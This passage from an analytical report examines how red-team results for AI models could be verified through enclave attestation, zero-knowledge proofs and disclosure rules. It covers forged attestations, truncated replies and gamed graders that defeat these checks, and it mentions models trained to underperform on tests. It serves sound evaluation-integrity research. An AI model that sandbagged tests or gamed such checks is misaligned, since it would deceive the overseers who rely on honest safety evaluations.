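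Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider serve the full model after auditing only the smaller copy, which they call a valid approximation. The attestation proves where the copy came from, but not that it refuses the same requests as the full model. Example Labs should give the quantized copy its own manifest and not carry results over between the two. In the paper's text, the enclave signs the audit result along with the hashes, but the pseudocode for that step omits the result. This is probably a mistake, but software that followed the pseudocode would let the host attach any score to a genuine report.

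The serving step would show whether users get the system in the log, which outsiders can now only investigate by comparing patterns of answers. Running language models this way is no longer novel. Bicakci cites a technical design that Anthropic has published and a Microsoft Azure service with a publicly verifiable policy on which model, software and system prompt may run. For Example-3, the enclave would have to check everything in M-07, including the classifiers and the system prompt.

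The connection between user and enclave is a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers work by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on *diversion attacks*, in which a user checks a genuine enclave but sends data to a different, compromised machine. Sardar tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Anyone who builds a served-model check for a red-team log should test it against this attack first.

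### What the test on Llama-3.1-8B cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages that may draw a toxic reply). For comparison, they ran the same prompts on two ordinary processors without an enclave and on a graphics processor (GPU). The GPU ran the model at 16 bits per weight, and the others used a 4-bit copy.

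| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

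The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure is right (5.80 / 2.61), but the table puts the second at about 48 (5.80 / 0.12). The 21.7 comes from 2.61 / 0.12, which compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to a GPU. The prototype's enclave runs on ordinary processors, so both the 2.2 and the 21.7 multipliers apply to it. Schnabl and colleagues correctly attribute the 21.7 to the use of ordinary processors in their discussion of trade-offs, but the introduction and conclusion attribute it to the enclave.

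The enclave's own protection accounts for little of that factor of 48. On the same four cores, the model ran only about 10% slower inside the enclave. Using the enclave still more than doubled the cost, mainly because it required renting an eight-core machine and leaving four cores to the host. The rest of the factor comes from running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves didn't support.

Time is a bigger problem than money. If each of the firm's 250 attempts used 2,000 tokens, the campaign would cost $29 in the enclave and 60 cents on the GPU, but it would take about 75 hours instead of 41 minutes. A larger model would be slower still. Enclaves with GPUs may reduce the overhead, though neither of the groups that give figures for it measured it themselves. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to perhaps a factor of five, while Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 article from Nvidia, which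 makes the GPUs, for an overhead of less than 5%.

The scores also show how little a signature adds to a weak test. Without a GPU, the rate of toxic answers ranged from 1.7% to 2.4%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's answers. With 500 prompts, a gap of that size is well within chance. A provider could run the audit three times, publish the lowest rate, and have a valid attestation for it. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are jailbreak attempts, or about nine in 500, so even a result reported honestly would provide very little information about jailbreaks.

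### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Llama's weights are public, so the Cambridge prototype had no secret model to protect. In 2024, the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined had run an earlier trial with the UK's AISI and Anthropic, using GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of biology data. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they call the first evaluation in which both sides had something to keep secret. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, whose weights are secret.

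The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

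Both tests ran in Google's cloud. The AILuminate test used one Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's type of enclave. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange, and nothing could run until both sides approved the code.

Approving code is difficult when the code is secret. Google doesn't want to reveal how it runs Gemini, but AVERI can't approve a program that might copy its prompts to Google. The paper's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions from an agreed list. Such a list includes matrix multiplication but not opening a network connection, so the other side can see that the hidden code can't send anything out.

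For the AILuminate test, access looked like this.

| Material | Google | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Prompts | No, if the enclave worked as intended | Yes | No |
| Model's answers | No, if the enclave worked as intended | Yes, and its staff graded them | No |

The paper doesn't report scores, the number of prompts, or any hash of the weights or prompts that an outsider could compare with a later test. It shows that two organisations can run such a test without handing over their secrets, but it tells readers nothing about how safe the model is. A red-team log would need to publish at least the attestation and the hashes, and preferably the score.

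Trask and colleagues acknowledge three shortcomings. First, Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary functions, and replacing them all would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or hold it to the agreed list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Second, outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because each build uses private signing keys, though the source is open and an outside party has validated the build process. Third, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

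Each of these might be tolerable alone, but together they meant that AVERI had to trust Google for more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. In this test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, checked the attestation and supplied code that nobody else could fully inspect. That code ran inside the enclave, where the prompts were readable. The operating system should have stopped it from sending them out, but nobody outside Google can rebuild the operating system to check. Half of the paper's 30 authors also work at Google. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and the arrangement is still far better than sending them through an ordinary connection.

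The solution is mostly ordinary work, such as rewriting the proprietary functions and having someone else verify the attestation. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main bottleneck.

### Attacks on the chips

Anyone who steals a chip's signing key can produce a valid attestation, with any score, for a test that never took place. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed at least five attacks that steal such keys or forge reports in other ways.

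Two of the attacks on enclaves require physical access to the server. TEE.fail needs equipment costing less than $1,000 (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install. The other three attacks use only software. Tom's Hardware reports that one of these, Fabricked, succeeded every time. Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret of AMD's Milan processors in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another attack on AMD processors.

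| Attack | Disclosed | Physical access | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Needed | Keys from Intel and AMD enclaves; also defeats attestation of Nvidia GPUs |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Not needed | AMD: forged reports, access to protected memory |
| Milan root secret | May 2026 | Not needed | AMD Milan only: forged reports for any firmware version |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Needed | Intel and AMD: interference with protected machines; forged reports on Intel TDX |
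| Mior | September 2026 | Not needed | AMD: forged reports, access to protected memory |

The manufacturers do not consider protection against physical attacks part of what their products promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. In December 2025, however, AMD released protections against a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope too.

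AMD told Shen and Qin that an internal expert saw no need for action on the Milan root secret, because an attacker must first exploit another flaw, which builds on one already public. That is true, but Shen and Qin had exploited the whole chain. An attacker who has the root secret can also sign as if the chip had the newest firmware, so requiring up-to-date firmware does not protect a verifier.

For an ordinary cloud customer, the position on physical attacks is fairly reasonable, since large data centres have guards and the operator has little reason to attack one customer's data. But if Example Labs runs a red-team test on its own servers, it has physical access and would also gain from a false score. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) doesn't discuss AI tests, but it describes hiding a computation from the company that hosts it as one purpose of enclaves.

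Moving the test to a guarded data centre is not enough, because a cheat could attack a server in an office and claim that the test ran in the data centre. An attestation report contains no evidence of where the chip is or who can touch it (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025). In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the data centre's operator sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its chips. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the attestation report has a certificate. In Sakurai's tests, this added about five milliseconds. The scheme assumes that nobody attacks the machines inside the data centre, so it would prove little if Example Labs certified its own chips. The host should be a company with no stake in the result. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix in 2026.

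A more ambitious proposal is to put AI chips in sealed enclosures, where any tampering would wipe the keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design and argues that it is feasible, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

Example Labs could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. If readers accept a score only when all the reports agree, a forger has to break every type of chip. But the prompts and weights are then exposed to anyone who can break just one type. For a prompt set about bioweapons, the added risk of a leak probably outweighs the added protection against forgery.

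To limit the damage from attacks on enclaves, each attested entry should include the chip type and firmware version, so that readers can find the affected entries when a new attack becomes public. Entries that witnesses confirmed were in the log long before the disclosure deserve more trust than later ones, but not full trust, because someone may have known of the attack earlier.

Even if no one attacks the enclave, everyone has to trust the hardware maker. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon designs the hardware and runs the cloud, so it could cheat without colluding with another company. Cryptographic proof would remove the need for this trust, but Bicakci thinks it still takes too much computation for large language models.

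### Large models, agents and human attackers

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. The enclave must therefore span many chips and machines. Every machine and chip needs attestation and every link between them needs encryption, since one unchecked machine could run part of a different model or copy the prompts. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Trask and colleagues still list linked clusters as their next step, so nobody in this line of work has yet shown a double-blind test on one of the largest models.

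Agents are also hard to test in an enclave, because the enclave protects the prompts by blocking outgoing messages, while an agent under attack may need to browse websites, read emails or call other services. The tester can put simulated versions of these inside the enclave, which works for a fixed scenario but much less well for the open internet.

Fixed prompt sets suit an enclave best, because the firm can commit to the prompts before the test and a program can grade the answers. An automated attacker that adapts to each answer works nearly as well, but the log entry would contain a hash of the attacking program instead of a hash of the prompts. If the attacker is itself a large model, the enclave must have room for it too.

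Human red-teamers choose prompts in response to the model's answers, so there are no prompts to commit to beforehand. The enclave can still host Example-3 and sign each conversation, which would prove that the transcripts are genuine. But no measurement covers the tester, so the attestation can't show whether the person was skilled or tried hard. People may also have to grade the difficult answers, as AVERI's staff did, and those grades come from outside the enclave.

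Secrecy from the developer, the main attraction of a double-blind test, can even make faults harder to fix. If the firm finds a working jailbreak, Example Labs has to see the prompt to fix the fault. The lab can then train on that prompt, so it is no longer a secret test.

Training can also undermine a fixed test. A model can be trained to underperform on it, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this a very difficult open problem. An attestation would still accurately record that model's low score. Hidden prompts help only if the model can't tell from their style that it is being tested.

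Example Labs could have the outside firm's staff attack M-07 through the ordinary test gateway, with auditors sampling the sealed records. The firm would also keep a separate set of prompts that the lab has never seen and run them in an enclave at a neutral host whenever the manifest changes. Readers could then compare M-07 with M-08 on the same hidden prompts without relying on Example Labs to report either score.

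## Proving an outcome with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that anyone can check. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Unlike a score signed inside an enclave, which can't be trusted if someone has stolen the chip's key, the proof doesn't rely on a chip. For EX-0412 the statement would be: "I hold a prompt that matches this commitment, and when the model that matches this hash is run on the prompt, it gives an answer that this grader marks as harmful."

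### What is public, hidden and proved

| Public | Hidden |
|---|---|
| $C$, the commitment to the prompt | $x$, the prompt, and its nonce |
| $C_W$, a commitment to the weights | $W$, the weights |
| $G$, the grading program | $y$, the model's answer |
| The grade, "harmful" | |

Example Labs, as the prover, shows that it has hidden values for which all of these hold at once:

$$C = H(\text{nonce}, x), \qquad C_W = \text{Com}(W), \qquad y = F(W, x), \qquad G(y) = \text{harmful}$$

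$F$ is the calculation the model performs, and $\text{Com}$ is the method of committing to the weights.

The proof has to include the grader because of the last equation. If the proof stopped at $y$, Example Labs would have to either publish the bread recipe so readers could grade it or ask them to trust its own grade.

The equations must also share the same hidden values, and the statement must include every public item. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) proved the output of reward models, which closely resemble automated graders because they score other models' answers. For comparison, they built a version that proved only the calculation, and its proofs stayed valid after they swapped in a different request number, model commitment or configuration.

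### From a neural network to a proof

1. Convert the model to whole numbers. Ordinary rounding can change a model's results from one run to the next, but a proof needs exactly one correct result for each operation. The software therefore uses integers within fixed limits and replaces curved functions with tables of precomputed values. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) adds that the rules for rescaling the numbers must also be fixed in advance.
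2. Write the model as an *arithmetic circuit*, a long list of additions, multiplications and table lookups. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so only the remainder after dividing by the prime counts. With a prime of 7, "3 × 5 = 1" would be true, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses a prime of about two billion and has to prove limits on the numbers, so that a prover can't exploit this effect.
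3. Run the circuit, record every intermediate value, and commit to the whole record.
4. Check the equations at random points.
5. Remove the need for a live checker. The software hashes everything the prover has sent so far and uses the result as the next random choice. A zero-knowledge system also adds random masks, so that the values it reveals say nothing about the data.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The *sumcheck* protocol lets someone check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims they add up to 10. The formula $f(x, y) = 3 + x - 2y$ gives all four when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1.

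1. The prover adds up the two values of $y$ and sends the result, $g(x) = 4 + 2x$. The checker confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10$.
2. The checker picks a random $x$, say 5, and works out $g(5) = 14$. The prover sends $h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 - 2y$, and the checker confirms that $h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14$.
3. The checker picks a random $y$, say 7, and works out $h(7) = -6$. The prover opens its commitment at that single point, and $f(5, 7)$ is indeed −6.

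A prover who claimed 11 would have to send a false $g$. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false $g$ almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random $x$. The prover then has to lie again in the next round, and the final opening exposes the lie. Real systems choose each random value from so many possibilities that a false claim has practically no chance of passing. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

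### Proving a total

The easiest thing to prove is a total over grades already in the log, because nobody has to run the model again. Suppose two of five attempts succeeded, and Example Labs wants to publish "2 of 5" now but keep the individual grades sealed for 90 days.

Unlike SHA-256 commitments, Pedersen commitments can be added together. Each Pedersen commitment has the form $g^v h^r$, where $v$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the nonce. In this toy version, $g$ is 2, $h$ is 3, and all results are remainders after division by 23.

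| Attempt | Grade (hidden) | Nonce (hidden) | Commitment (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Anyone can multiply the five commitments to get 23,328, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Example Labs publishes the total, 2, and the sum of the nonces, 27. Since $2^2 \times 3^{27}$ also leaves a remainder of 6, the total is right. A claimed total of 1 would have left a remainder of 3.

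Example Labs could still cheat by committing to −1 for one of the refusals, which would cancel out a success. Each entry therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof that its grade is 0 or 1. Each proof takes roughly 100 bytes, so 10,000 of them come to about a megabyte, and a laptop can produce them in seconds.

The toy numbers are far too small to be safe. Because $3^7$ leaves a remainder of 2, a success with nonce 0 and a failure with nonce 7 have the same commitment. With numbers of about 256 bits and a suitable choice of $g$ and $h$, nobody can find such a match without a large quantum computer.

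If the log already uses SHA-256, Example Labs can instead use a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that runs an ordinary program on hidden inputs and proves that the program produced the published output. The program would read the grades and nonces, hash them, compare the hashes with the log and print the total.

Either way, the proof only shows that the sealed grades add up, not that they are right.

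### Proving one run of a model

Proving that the model gave a particular answer is much harder. Ordinary AI chips multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that provers need numbers of 31 to 256 bits and must also account for every intermediate value. For one text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values, or 37 million per token.

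In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed proving a secret model's score on public test questions. The same year, zkLLM proved a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took about 22 seconds to prove a run of the small GPT-2, but memory was a serious limit. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT needed 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens and 532.4 for 256.

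Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Sable proves runs of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open source, proves runs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check that the promised model answered them. The table takes zkLLM's figures from Xia and colleagues and the others from Solberg.

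| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13 billion | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Proving time per token | 0.39 s | 0.023 s | 0.009 s |
| Memory | One 40 GB GPU | Up to 188 GB besides the GPU | About 260 GB besides the GPU |
| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The hardware and text lengths differ, so the table shows progress only roughly. Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as its own engine takes to process the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

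FlashProve's figures also cover less than they seem to, because by default each proof takes a 1,024-token text as input and checks only the next token. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but it uses a looser test than requiring each token to be the one the model ranked highest.

Both systems prove an integer version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. In Solberg's test, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. If the differences were independent, the versions would agree on ten tokens in a row only 23% of the time. A prompt that gets the bread recipe from the normal Example-3 might therefore get a refusal from the integer version, or the reverse. For a valid result, the outside firm would have to attack the integer version itself, under its own manifest.

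*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by proving randomly chosen parts of the normal model's run, with an allowance for rounding. One proof took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion weights. The method is meant to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model, and its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation or just under half of the answer's tokens. Song explicitly doesn't promise to catch small changes to the answer. This is a serious gap for a red-team log, because changing a few words can turn a working recipe into a useless one. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 6.6 times as many samples and still leaves room for a few changed words.

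### What 10,000 attempts would cost

To prove a whole evaluation, Example Labs would have to prove thousands of runs, grade each answer inside the proof and add up the grades. Proving the runs alone would require roughly this much.

| | Sable, 4,096 tokens per attempt | FlashProve, 1,024 tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one GPU | 257 hours | 26 hours |
| Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour | $640 | $64 |
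| Size of all proofs | 1.4 TB | 188 GB |

Checking all the Sable proofs would take another 53 hours on one processor core. FlashProve's column assumes the default mode, which checks one token per attempt. It also assumes a GPU price of $2.50 per hour, which is implied by Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request, but FlashProve's GPU may cost more.

Proving the grader's calculation can cost as much as proving the model's. If Example Labs used a second 32-billion-weight model to grade the answers, the Sable bill would roughly double to $1,280. Liao and colleagues needed 206 seconds to prove one score from an 8-billion-weight reward model on 512 tokens, which comes to 572 GPU-hours for 10,000 scores. Linking the calculation to the committed weights took three-quarters of that time. Xia and colleagues found a similar overhead in proofs of fine-tuning and report that it hardly depends on the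 length of the text. Proving several attempts together therefore saves time. Sable proves four texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds together, compared with 370 seconds separately.

For a proper test of M-07, the proof would also have to cover its classifiers, system prompt and fallback model. A company could still afford the computing, but neither system was designed for this job, which is the harder problem.

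Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and their public statement includes the prompt and answer, so the proofs could go to an auditor but not into a public log. Solberg also warns that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and two campaigns of this size would reach that number.

Users of FlashProve already know their own prompts, but a log has to hide prompts from the public. Hiding the prompt and proving that it matches its commitment should add little proving time. Sable can prove one step of the BLAKE3 hash function, which covers 64 bytes, in 2.8 microseconds, so a 16-kilobyte conversation would take under a millisecond. The proof would also have to cover the conversion of text into the model's numerical input. Liao and colleagues leave that step out, so in their system the committed text could in principle differ from the model's input.

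A lab could also use the model's random choices to cheat. Suppose Example-3 reveals the recipe half the time. Example Labs could run the prompt ten times, get at least one refusal with a probability of 99.9%, and prove only a run that ended in refusal. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random choices and accepts truncated replies. If Example-3 gave a warning and then the recipe, Example Labs could cut the reply after the warning and prove what looks like a refusal.

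*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to proving an evaluation, because it proves how well a committed model performs on texts that an auditor chooses. Proving this takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, but the proof covers only some of the model's operations.

### Google's hidden circuit

The closest real case comes from quantum computing. On 30 March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer resources than people had thought. They had designed the quantum circuits (lists of operations on qubits) but didn't want to give them to attackers. Publishing the estimate without evidence could also have done harm. Babbush and Neven (2026) argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing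 quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsubstantiated estimates can themselves damage public confidence in a currency.

Google therefore published zero-knowledge proofs, which Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes in detail. The hidden input was a circuit for point addition, a calculation that the full attack repeats many times. An ordinary program, running on a zero-knowledge virtual machine called SP1, simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped with an error if any result was wrong. It also counted the qubits and the operations, including Toffoli gates, which are especially resource-intensive on a real quantum computer. The public output was a set of upper limits on these counts.

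A circuit that failed on 0.1% of inputs would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of passing. In a red-team proof, the prompt would replace the circuit, and the model and grader would replace the simulator.

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits, a security firm, produced a proof that Google's checking software accepted and that beat Google's results on every measure. The firm did this by using two flaws it had found in the simulator, not by making a quantum breakthrough.

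Each operation in the hidden file had a code from 0 to 17 for its type. The program didn't check the range, presumably because extra checks make a proof take more computation. It used the code twice, first to choose which counter to increase and then to choose what to do to the qubits. Trail of Bits found codes outside the range that skipped the counter but still carried out the operation. Trail of Bits' circuit used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, but the program reported none.

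The program also didn't check that an operation's two inputs and its output were different qubits. If all three were the same, the operation reset the qubit to zero. A real quantum circuit can't do this, because its operations must be reversible. The resets let the firm build the calculation from ordinary logic, which needs fewer operations.

The mathematics of the proof system worked as intended, and the program had run on some hidden input and produced those numbers, but the program itself was wrong. Babbush and colleagues released a patched version on 15 April, and Trail of Bits writes that the group's scientific claims are unaffected.

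A grading program could fail in the same way, for example by running a successful attack and not counting it. Readers couldn't spot the forgery, because the evidence is in the hidden input. Once someone found the flaw, every proof made with the old program would be in doubt, including the honest ones. Example Labs could fix this by proving the same sealed records again with the corrected program, as long as it had kept the records and nonces. FlashProve has the same risk, because its developers proved the protocol secure with Lean, a computer proof checker, but only tested the programs that implement it.

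*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits comparable to Google's secret ones, along with the code, on 2 June, about two months after Google's announcement.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
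| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about 11% fewer gates, so it is fair to call them "comparable." According to Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Gidney explained that the team had already published the main technique in an October 2025 paper, and that the proof had drawn attention to the problem and shown everyone that a solution existed.

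A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but the statement itself can help an attacker. Attackers who read "There is a prompt of under 200 words that gets malware from M-07" learn that the search is worthwhile and roughly what to look for. Jailbreaks may be even easier to rediscover than quantum circuits, because attackers can test their guesses on the live product. But a developer may be able to fix a hosted model within weeks, while replacing the world's cryptography takes years. Example Labs should therefore delay publishing a proof of a successful attack until it has a fix, as it would with the outcome itself.

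### What the statement leaves out

Example Labs could prove that its model refused all 10,000 of 10,000 weak prompts. It could add another grader inside the proof to rate how serious each prompt is, but readers would then have to trust that grader too. It is simpler to have the outside firm write the prompts and commit to them before the test.

Neither a proof nor an attestation can show that the grader is right, and hiding the text makes bad grades harder to notice. A tester who earns a reward for each jailbreak can download a public grader, search for harmless conversations that it marks as harmful, and prove a "success" without revealing the text.

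A proof can cover every entry between two checkpoints, so that Example Labs can't skip an unfavorable one, but it can't cover an attempt that nobody logged.

### When the judge is a person

Some answers need the judgement of a human expert, such as a biologist, which can't be written into the circuit because it isn't a program. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study checks that depend on an outside source, or *oracle*, which could be an expert, a laboratory experiment or the web. They prove that no method can make all such checks zero-knowledge, even if the checker is allowed to do considerably more work than the original computation.

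Their argument uses a huge table of random bits. The secret is the label of a row that contains only zeros, and anyone who knows a row's label can ask the oracle about its cells. A cheat could pick an ordinary row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise do what an honest prover does. The checker can expose the cheat only by asking the oracle about that row. A method that catches cheats must therefore make the checker ask about an honest prover's row as well, which requires learning the secret. Similarly, readers who want to confirm the biologist's judgement need the conversation so that they can show it to the biologist.

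The same limit applies to *debate*, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both systems know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the single checker.

The result doesn't rule out every case, and it doesn't affect a grader that is an ordinary program. Chiesa and colleagues also show a way round it. If the oracle signs each answer, the prover can keep the conversation secret and prove that it holds one with a valid signature. The signer sees the conversation, and everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine judgements and keep the signing key safe.

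Signatures would also help a tester who doesn't have the weights. The outside firm has only the prompt, so it can't prove a run of Example-3 by itself. If the test gateway signs each conversation, the firm can prove that it holds a signed conversation that G-4 marks as harmful, without proving the model's run. This would take far less computation, but readers would have to trust whoever holds the gateway's key. An enclave could hold the key, but readers would then have to trust the chip again.

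The firm doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof for a single attempt. The biologist can read the record behind EX-0412, sign the statement "the record behind this commitment is a partial success" and put it in the log. A zero-knowledge proof becomes useful when the statement combines many signed grades. For example, the firm could prove that 12 of 250 sealed grades are successes and that one of three named biologists signed each grade, without revealing which attempts succeeded or who graded each one.

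## Who runs the log, who may open it and what the law requires

Before a biologist can sign a grade for EX-0412, someone has to let them read the record. Example Labs and the outside firm each have a copy, and the witnesses have no power to open either. If the firm has signed a broad confidentiality agreement, Example Labs alone decides who can read either copy.

### Where testers can report a jailbreak today

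*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens to outsiders who find a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

There is often nowhere to report a jailbreak. They write that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. Google relies on buttons inside its products, such as a thumbs-down, which don't let a researcher describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

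OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. It is unclear whether a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Under terms like these, a researcher probably couldn't sign a public log entry, publish a gateway receipt or show an auditor the sealed record.

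The developers also grade the reports themselves, often with unpublished rubrics. They have a reason to grade low, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how many jailbreaks developers have under-graded, and an outsider could hardly count them while both the findings and the grades are confidential.

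Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report without a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, but the programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects government pressure after the Fable 5 dispute, not the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but one reason to be stricter about biology is that no patch can undo the publication of a recipe for a pathogen.

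They would keep only the full prompts and the harmful answers confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would publish their rubrics and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign the decision, and the published statistics would include it. A contract for a red-team log would also need to permit signing entries and publishing receipts.

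### The clearing house and FLARE-AI

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would take in jailbreak reports for all developers.

1. A researcher passes an identity check and submits the jailbreak once.
2. The clearing house grades it on a common rubric, with help from outside specialists.
3. It tells all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a deadline for repairs.
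4. After the deadline, it helps the researcher publish, pays a bounty from money that the developers contribute, and reports how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

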